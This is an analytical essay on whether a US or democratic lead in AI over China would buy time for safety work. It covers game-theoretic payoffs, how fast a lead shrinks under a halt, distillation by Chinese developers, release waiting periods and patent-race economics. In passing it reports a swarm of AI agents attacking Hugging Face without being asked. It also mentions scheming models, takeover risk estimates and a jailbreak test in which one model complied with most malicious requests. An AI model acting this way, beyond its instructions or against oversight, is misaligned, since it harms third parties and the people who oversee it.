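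The example leaves out war and coups. If racing raised those risks by more than 10 points in total, it would no longer be worthwhile. The example also compares racing with never building superintelligence, but a leader that spent three months of a seven-month lead on safety would give China a much smaller opening.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

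The rival's choice matters as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. The numbers show how much one country values each outcome:

| This country | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 10 |
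| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, if the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

The numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 50%. A government confident of controlling its AI might value sole possession at more than 10, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides mainly disagree about how good it would be to win unopposed. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because of the risks of war, a coup and losing control of the AI.

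Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

### Making the lead longer

A leader can also use its AI to lengthen its lead and spend the extra time on safety. This middle course does not require a decisive advantage. Slowing a rival lengthens the lead even if the leader stops advancing. For example, a rival seven months behind would need 14 months to catch up if it were slowed to half its usual speed.

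The leader has to slow every close rival. Suppose again that Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Halving OpenAI's speed would give Anthropic only four months. A law that made both American companies stop would give them seven, and they could gain more only if China slowed down too.

Regulation is the most direct way to slow rivals in the same country. The leader could use its AI to demonstrate dangers to lawmakers and help regulators test models. Carlsmith is relatively optimistic about domestic regulation and points out that aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. A regulator could likewise approve AI systems without controlling them. The leader would profit from rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, so lawmakers would need independent advice.

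A leader might offer rivals in other countries safety methods or a share of the benefits of its AI if they slowed down. Each side would have to check that the other was complying without learning its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, though they call this speculative.

The leader or its government could also interfere with rivals directly, with export controls on chips or sabotage. Chip controls become less effective as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival that lost half its chips could make up the difference in about eight months. Sabotage invites retaliation and makes later deals harder. It also requires the leader to trust its AI with hacking, where a scheming system could do great harm.

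The middle course looks more like a bid for dominance as the leader relies more on force. Carlsmith worries especially about one country using AI-powered military superiority to restrain all the others. Restricting algorithmic research would be harder than monitoring chips, and he thinks the surveillance needed to be confident of catching secret projects would be frightening in itself. The middle course is therefore easiest to defend when the leader accepts the same limits as its rivals and someone other than the leader enforces them.

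### Whether the winner would keep its promise

A developer that puts off safety work until it has won is asking others to trust that it will do the work then. Before it wins, governments can intervene, employees can resign and rivals can respond if it breaks its word. A decisive strategic advantage would remove most of that pressure.

The winner would still have one strong reason to be careful, because it would probably be among the victims if it lost control of its AI. Its promise to work on alignment is therefore more believable than a promise to share power. But it would act only on dangers it recognised. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States would treat safety as an important goal. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

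A winner that took the danger seriously might still wait less time than others would like. Under Bostrom's rule, a ruler whose own risk of death is 5% a year, roughly that of an 80-year-old, should wait a year only if doing so would lower a 20% chance of catastrophe by at least 3.9 percentage points, about twice the reduction the average person needs. An elderly ruler who cared only about their own survival would therefore launch sooner than most people should want.

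Winning the race would not necessarily remove the pressure to hurry. Unless the winner used its advantage to stop other developers, they would carry on and might catch up before it had finished its safety work. The winner might have to dominate them for years to get the time that winning was supposed to provide. If it was unwilling to do that, it would have reason to keep racing.

Companies have struggled to keep much smaller promises. OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never honoured the commitment. A developer would be more believable if it gave up part of its lead for safety work while governments and rivals could still hold it to its word.

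## The argument that an American or democratic lead makes safety possible

Many supporters of American leadership in AI say they would use a lead to make AI safer. They argue that the United States, or a group of democracies, must stay well ahead of China because only a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. A lead of a year or two, short of a decisive strategic advantage, might be enough if the leader used part of that time to work on safety.

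### How the argument developed

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made an influential early version of this argument, proposing to build a healthy American lead and later spend part of it on safety.

Amodei approached the subject in terms of national power. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) was mostly about AI's benefits, but it described the systems he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, from early 2025, Schneider asked him what such systems would do for a country. He compared them to gaining 10 million people with Nobel-level expertise in every field, and expected them to strengthen the country's economy, science, intelligence services and defence. In a 2026 statement on open-weight models, published by Anthropic, he said his primary concern was that authoritarian governments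 would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression.

By January 2026, Amodei was also linking the lead to safety. In Davos, he criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China, because he thought this left AI companies less time to understand the technology and its risks. He said they could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

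In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI capabilities by 2028 if they closed the gaps in export controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models. Anthropic expects this lead to let democracies set the rules for AI, reduce the pressure on companies to skip safety testing, and give the United States leverage over Beijing.

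In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies should slow down after all, within the limits of the American lead. He wants that lead to be "as large as possible", and proposes restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises these measures. His two reasons for the new position concern the danger rather than the size of the lead. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

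Put together, these statements give an argument with four premises:

1. A larger lead gives the leading side more time to be careful.
2. The leading side will use that time for safety.
3. The time will be long enough to make AI much safer.
4. The measures that widen the lead will not make the rival speed up or refuse to cooperate.

### What being ahead is worth

Anthropic supports the first premise by describing what would happen without a lead. If Chinese models were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release new models before testing them properly. Governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, and Trump's opposition to slowing down is consistent with it.

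A measured lead may give a country less time than it seems to. Greenblatt thinks AI companies' security is so weak that the most capable adversaries could easily steal their models. If he is right, a country cannot count on a meaningful lead until its companies protect their models much better.

A country with weaker models can also lead in using AI. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster in its economy and security services. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes this as China's actual strategy, which is to accept models one or two years behind America's and build them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter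 too.

This objection also weakens the case against slowing down. If a few months' advantage in models does not decide the balance of power, the United States gives up less by spending those months on safety. Someone who thinks a small gap would be decisive has more reason both to want a lead and never to spend it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A seven-month lead is about a fifth as long.

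### Whether the leader would use the time

Anthropic supports its claim that American companies would be more careful leaders by comparing safety practices. Only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI, an American government testing centre, used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

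These differences are large, but they mostly concern misuse. They do not show how well either side would handle a scheming model, or whether the more careful side would slow down once it was ahead.

Even in its favourable scenario, Anthropic does not describe companies slowing down to study their models. The American lead is still growing in 2028, and democracies use their "breathing room" to set rules and norms. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the country could use it for safety, but a government could follow all of Anthropic's recommendations without ever doing so.

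Political leaders may also treat a lead as something to protect. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump said the United States was ahead of China and stressed the need to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, shortening the lead would look like a failure, however large the lead was.

Qian got no clear answer in Washington on how large a lead would be enough. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. Supporters could answer her by saying in advance what size is enough and what they would do once they had it. Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead comes closest, but it commits nobody to slowing down once the country reaches it.

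If lawmakers started drafting rules only after the United States had gained a 12-month lead, the lead might also run out before they decided how to use it. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that waiting for a larger lead is unnecessary. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years, and concludes that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. If so, the United States could adopt such rules now. But a slowdown of a year or more would reduce the lead much more than testing requirements would, so this argument supports only modest rules.

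### Whether the time would be enough

People who support a slowdown differ by a factor of about ten in how much time they think safety needs. The table compares some of their estimates with the current American lead of about seven months and with the top of Anthropic's range.

| Who | Extra time they want | Share covered by 7 months | Share covered by 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, to reduce the danger greatly | 1 to 2 years | 29–58% | All of it |
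| Greenblatt, for substantially lower risk | 2 to 3 years | 19–29% | 67–100% |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | About 10 years | 6% | 20% |

Greenblatt estimates that if Anthropic had a lead of only three months and spent it well on safety, the chance of an AI takeover would be perhaps 20%, even on assumptions favourable to the company.

The table assumes that each month of delay uses up a month of the lead. That may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers rely heavily on fast-following. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes, for reasons like this, that the United States could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think. Even so, no plausible adjustment would extend a seven-month lead to ten years.

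The United States could also use its advantage in compute for safety. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Greenblatt suggests that democracies could spend only as much compute on capabilities as their rival does and use the rest for safety. At 11 to one, that would leave ten-elevenths of American compute for safety. He warns that China might steal the results, and that once AI systems do most of the research, progress could be so fast that cutting compute by a factor of five or ten would not delay it by many months.

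In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that any national lead will be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them. Since the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

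He therefore reverses the usual order, putting negotiation first and keeping the lead as a fallback. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

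Amodei rejects an early pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In November he still listed coordination with China as the third step of his plan. The disagreement depends largely on whether a deal is achievable. Amodei was pessimistic about this in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi summarises his view as being that others would go ahead regardless. Greenblatt thinks both sides could verify and enforce a slowdown. One simple version would have each country destroy a large part of its compute. He expects a useful deal to be harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties and doubts that governments currently have the will to make one.

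### How Beijing sees a widening lead

If a lead alone cannot provide enough time, China has to slow down too, and the measures that widen the lead could make China less willing to do so. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one country takes steps to protect itself, other countries feel less safe and respond in kind, and all end up in more danger.

Amodei's essays give Beijing some reason for alarm. His proposed coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries, although he hopes the whole world will eventually join. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", a proposal he makes in *The Adolescence of Technology*.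 A Chinese official who read this would have little reason to think a longer American lead was meant for safety research.

Beijing called the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing would probably say such things in public whatever it believed, so the statements are weak evidence about its plans. But they do suggest that China would resist a slowdown that the United States designed to keep its lead.

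China might respond to export controls by building its own chips faster. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic sees little sign that the controls have sped up China's chip industry. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. These figures put Huawei far behind, with the gap widening, but they don't measure how much it would have produced without the controls. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, criticises the company for unfounded confidence and for ignoring contrary evidence.

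China might also decide to race harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies a model of a race between two countries, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the situation that Amodei's essay assumes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage of the pause. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect. Agreement also becomes less likely as the advantage of winning grows.

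If the model is roughly right, American warnings that AI could escape human control give Beijing a reason to slow down, but American claims that the winner will dominate the world give it a reason to speed up. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing AI incident data with Beijing. The model has only two players and leaves out a lot, including the companies, but it suggests that information about accidents could be as useful as restrictions on chips.

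thezvi supports export controls and still thinks that an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. The United States could, in principle, keep the controls and change how it explains them. Whether Beijing would care about the explanation while it was short of chips is harder to say.

Supporters of a lead reply that it gives the United States bargaining power. If China had as many chips as the United States, it would be in a good position to race and would have less reason to accept a mutual slowdown. On this view, a country should give up its advantage only as part of a treaty, as in arms control. Anthropic likewise thinks that safety talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein agree that the United States needs leverage and recommend threatening to restrict trade.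 But they think China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

The reply works only if the United States is willing to give something up eventually. A lead can secure an agreement if China expects looser controls or access to the benefits of AI once it agrees to slow down. If the United States aims to stay as far ahead as possible, China gets nothing for cooperating. Amodei wants to pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls", so other benefits would have to make the offer attractive.

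Export controls have not ended all cooperation between the United States and China. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. But a hotline requires almost nothing of either side, so it is weak evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown.

### A national lead and competing companies

Even if all four premises hold, one company cannot use a national lead to slow down on its own. If the American lead over China grew from seven months to 24 while OpenAI stayed two months behind Anthropic, Anthropic could still slow down for only two months before OpenAI caught up.

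Anthropic blames close Chinese rivals for the temptation to release models without enough testing, but American companies are closer to one another. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A longer national lead would ease the pressure from Chinese developers, but American companies would still face pressure from one another.

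An American lead could still help a government, because officials who worried less about China might be readier to make every American company slow down at once. The country could then use its lead for safety work. The argument therefore depends on someone making the companies slow down together. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also said at Davos that slowing down "would require some coordination".

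Companies cannot easily agree on limits among themselves because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and he wants an antitrust waiver to allow such agreements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic rules. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Alberto thinks two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier. If so, fewer companies would have to agree, but others could catch up while those two held back.

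Amodei also hopes that a leading company can change the industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work for outside evaluators or published risk assessments, which rivals can copy without falling far behind. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because a rival that ignores the example can take the lead.

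## How much of a lead a slowdown uses up

Amodei calls the American lead over China the limit on slowing down, and he assumes that each month of slowing loses a month of lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, makes the same assumption. 80,000 Hours quotes him as putting the lead at six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts". They would be right if China's speed didn't depend on America's, but Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models.

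The gross loss from a slowdown is the number of months of progress the leader gives up, and the net loss is how much its lead shrinks. A developer that stops for six months has a gross loss of six months, and one that works at half speed for six months has a gross loss of three. The net loss is smaller if the rival also slows down.

### A seven-month lead and a six-month halt

Suppose a leader with a seven-month lead makes no progress for six months. If the rival continues at its usual speed, the lead falls to one month. But if half of the rival's progress comes from following the leader, and that half disappears when the leader stops, the rival makes only three months' progress and the lead falls to four months. The one-half share is illustrative, although published estimates are also about half.

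In practice the rival would lose this help over time. When the leader stops, the rival still has seven months of the leader's finished work to learn from. The benefit shrinks as the gap closes, because the rival has less left to copy. The last column of the table assumes that the rival slows gradually from full speed to half speed as it catches up.

| Length of halt | Lead left if the rival keeps its full speed | Lead left if it drops to half speed at once | Lead left if it slows as it catches up |
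|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 2.1 months |
| 12 months | None, rival 5 months ahead | 1 month | None, rival 1 month ahead |

In the last column, the first three months of the halt use up 2.7 months of lead and the next three use up 2.2. Short halts therefore use up nearly as much lead as the simple view suggests. A leader that could stop its rival from learning from models already on the market would move towards the middle column, where four months of lead remain after a six-month halt instead of two.

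Some Chinese developers also worry about the limits of following. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, forbids his AI division to distil other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost also paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake Claude. But a follower that catches up can still do its own research, as the rival in the table does.

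### What following is worth to Chinese developers

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published the most direct attempt to estimate how much of a lead a slowdown would use up. It estimated that without any fast-following, Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones instead of six to seven. The difference is how much Chinese models gain by following American progress.

The estimate relies mainly on IFP's finding that distillation halves the 13-month lead that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce. IFP derives the 13 months from how capabilities have grown with compute, and its 16-fold figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP had little evidence for the roughly 6.5 months that distillation recovers, and relied on sources such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

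Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment that shows how strong the effect of distillation can be. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. American companies now use more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer that distils the results avoids much of that computation. But DeepSeek owned the model it was copying, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what a company gains by copying a rival's model when the rival tries to hide the model's reasoning. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in the same article, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

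Following is probably worth more than 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk, because distillation is only part of the advantage. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks far more cheaply. It can also hear about new methods, or steal them. Toner (2026) likewise told a Senate committee in written testimony that distillation is far from the only reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. Epoch AI gives an example from another field, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

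One objection is that Chinese developers may use their chips better. If so, a 16-fold advantage in compute would be worth less than 13 months, following would explain less of China's progress, and a slowdown would use up more of the lead. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ChinaTalk's writer is unconvinced by the objection, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and American companies also adopt the efficient methods that Chinese researchers discover.

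A lead longer than seven months would also change the calculation. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites work by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Suppose the true gap is nine months and the gap without following is still 13. Following then closes only four of those 13 months, a little under a third. If following supplies about that share of the rival's progress, a six-month halt would use up about four months of lead instead of three, but the leader would still have five months left instead of four.

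### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated AI research to use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much lead a slowdown would use up. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings and should by itself produce a 13-month lead, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half of their compute, that lead would fall to just under ten months. If Chinese developers still recovered half of the lead by following, the actual lead would shrink from six and a half months to just under five. This estimate assumes that the past relationship between compute and capability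 will hold, and it doesn't cover limits on automated research.

A government could also let compute grow more slowly instead of cutting it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model to estimate how this would affect AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. After a year at half the usual growth rate, the leader would be about six months behind where it would otherwise have been. The model assumes that AI can't keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone. If it can, limiting compute growth might slow the leader much less.

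Alternatively, companies could keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months by following American companies, and those companies hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese developers then go without roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, and notes that a government could combine them with limits on inputs.

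Release delays give safety researchers more time to test each model but no extra time before the next one. They also do little to stop spies, or researchers who share what they know. Epoch AI dates models by public release, so its estimate of the lead would shrink even if the true lead did not, which could alarm officials who rely on the estimate. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

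American companies have also begun to make it harder for competitors to catch up by training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Coding is especially hard to protect because developers can see what Claude does at each step even when its reasoning is hidden. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, the Chinese company MiniMax concentrated on coding and accounted for about 13 million of 16 million exchanges.

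If these defences work, the American lead should grow over time. But China's remaining progress will depend less on the United States, so each month of slowing will use up closer to a full month of the lead. Defences that take effect shortly before a slowdown also stop China from catching up on American work it has not yet copied.

### How a waiting period slows research

During a waiting period, researchers can't use a new frontier model to build better ones, so they have to keep using older models. Amodei wants legislation to set an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let a government agency extend it.

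A simplified example shows how the delay builds up. Suppose each new model takes four months of work at ordinary speed. Model A, which is ready now, makes research twice as fast as ordinary, Model B will make it four times as fast, and Model C eight times. Without a waiting period, the company finishes B after two months, C after three and D after three and a half.

With a one-month waiting period, the company works at ordinary speed for the first month, then switches to A and finishes B at two and a half months. It keeps working at A's speed for another month while it waits to use B, then switches to B and finishes C at four months. It continues at B's speed and finishes D at five months, just as the waiting period for C ends. The waiting period delays B by half a month, C by a month and D by a month and a half.

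The AI Futures Project has modelled the real proposal, and Lifland reports the results for two milestones. The first is an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is a system that could automate nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has agreed to try as an experiment, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

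The delay is thus about one waiting period at the first milestone and nearly two at the second. These figures don't account for any slowdown by Chinese developers. If they kept their usual speed, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up 50% to 70% of a seven-month lead by the second milestone. If they worked at half speed during the delay, it would use up 25% to 35%. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer.

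The project's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. They also assume that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law limited to models with "significantly greater capabilities" might achieve less, because a company could make many modest improvements and use each one immediately, depending on where regulators drew the line.

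How much of a lead a slowdown uses up also depends heavily on how much AI is speeding up AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

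Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that the company's AI systems could complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027* implied. If new models add less to research than the project assumes, withholding them for two months will delay progress less and use up less of the lead.

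### Why delaying one training run does so little

The project also modelled a six-week delay to pretraining, the large first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. Anthropic chose this kind of delay in 2026. The project estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but he still expects the 14-day waiting period to matter more if a company keeps it up throughout takeoff.

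The estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. Staff can run experiments, use existing models to help them, and improve those models through post-training, the later stage of training that refines how a model performs particular tasks. The company may also have more chips free for experiments. When pretraining starts, it can incorporate what researchers have learned by then, so the new model may be better than it would have been six weeks earlier. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model.

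The six-week delay therefore uses up very little of the lead and adds very little time before dangerous capabilities arrive. Staff could still use the six weeks to study existing models if the company moved them to that work.

### Leads that survive a slowdown

How much of a lead a slowdown uses up also depends on where the lead comes from. A lead in chips is fairly durable, because a rival cannot copy chips the way it copies methods. In November 2026 the US government restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Those chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

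The six months in that title refer to a lead in compute. If China lost all the rented chips it can use for advanced models, the American advantage in that kind of compute would grow by half. By IFP's figures, that would add only about two months to the American lead in capability before accounting for following, and about one month after.

The effect on individual developers could be much larger. VOA reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. American developers that slowed down would then have a slower rival. But the restrictions work only if the government enforces them, and ChinaTalk is unsure that it will. Large Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI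 industry hard* suggests that middlemen may find data centres in other countries.

A lead that depends on secrets can be lost in a single theft. Suppose a Chinese developer stole the leader's best model on the first day of a six-month halt. The seven-month lead would disappear at once, and even at half speed, the developer would be three months ahead when the leader resumed. IFP recommends that the government develop security guidelines for protecting models from theft and test them in its own facility. A company that plans to stop for months has a strong reason to tighten its security first.

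If AI research is speeding itself up, a leader that halts may also get little warning that a rival is catching up. Suppose the leader's speed doubled every two months during the seven months before it stopped, and the rival follows the same path. Five months into the halt, the rival has covered only about 45% of the distance, and it covers the rest in the last two months. A government that looked at the gap in capability after five months might conclude that it had plenty of time.

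An overhang of unused chips and ideas can also let a developer win back some of its lost lead after a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that this happens only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and progress can catch up to where it would have been. The slowdown would then use up less of the lead, but safety researchers would lose some of the time they had gained.

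In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof warns that pausing and resuming too early may leave no more time, or even less, for the critical period later. He prefers measures that a government can adjust as it learns more, such as a cap on compute that rises at a controlled rate or a tax that varies. A rising cap could let a leader slow down without a single date on which everyone starts racing again.

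## Leaders and laggards in patent races

Estimates of how fast a lead shrinks usually assume that a rival slows down only because it has less to learn from a leader that has stopped. A rival may also choose to work harder when it sees a chance to win, or to give up when it expects to lose. Economists have studied these reactions since around 1980 with models of patent races, in which companies spend money on research and the first to make a discovery earns most or all of the profit.

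### A race in which nobody is ahead

In the early models, by Loury in 1979 and by Lee and Wilde in 1980, a company can't build a lead because its chance of making the discovery depends only on what it spends now. Suppose two companies each spend enough for a 5% chance every month, and that one started two years ago and the other today. If neither has succeeded yet, both have a 5% chance next month and are equally likely to win, so the first company's two years of work give it no advantage.

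Economists call such a race memoryless. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, point out that it is not really a race, because no company can pull ahead. The companies compete hard until one of them makes the discovery.

A lead can exist only if past work counts. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, writes the rate at which a company makes the discovery as

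h = λu + γz^ψ

Here u is the company's current research effort and z is its accumulated knowledge. The numbers λ and γ measure how much each contributes, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as it accumulates. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless again. Suppose instead that each unit of effort adds 1 percentage point to the monthly rate and each unit of knowledge adds 0.2 points. If two companies each put in 5 units of effort a month, one with 15 units of knowledge has a rate of 8% a month and one with none has a rate of 5%. Knowledge can also fade, for instance when researchers leave.

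### Whether a monopolist outbids its challenger

A company that is ahead often has a profitable product to protect. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that such a company will outspend a challenger for the next patent to keep its monopoly. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) concluded that the challenger will spend more. A small example shows when each conclusion holds.

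Suppose an incumbent earns 10 from its existing product and would earn 12 if it also held the patent on a better one. If a challenger gets the patent, the two companies compete, and the incumbent earns 4 and the challenger 5. Gilbert and Newbery assume that the invention is certain, so the incumbent can't keep earning 10. It either owns the patent or faces a competitor who does. Winning is worth 12 − 4 = 8 to the incumbent and only 5 to the challenger, so the incumbent bids more. The same holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined, here 12 against 9.

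In Reinganum's model nobody knows whether or when anyone will succeed, so the incumbent may keep its old profits for a long time if it does nothing. Let q be the chance that the challenger would invent the product anyway. The incumbent's gain from having the invention is then

12 − [q × 4 + (1 − q) × 10] = 2 + 6q

The challenger has no existing profits to lose and gains 5. The incumbent has the stronger incentive only if q is above one half. Economists call the incumbent's reluctance to innovate the replacement effect, because part of its profit from the new product only replaces profit from the old one.

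The effect is stronger if the invention makes the old product worthless. Suppose the winner then gets 12 and the loser nothing. The incumbent gains 2 + 10q, which is never more than the challenger's 12.

| Chance that the challenger invents it anyway | Incumbent's gain if the old product still sells | Challenger's gain | Incumbent's gain if the old product becomes worthless | Challenger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
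| 10% | 2.6 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
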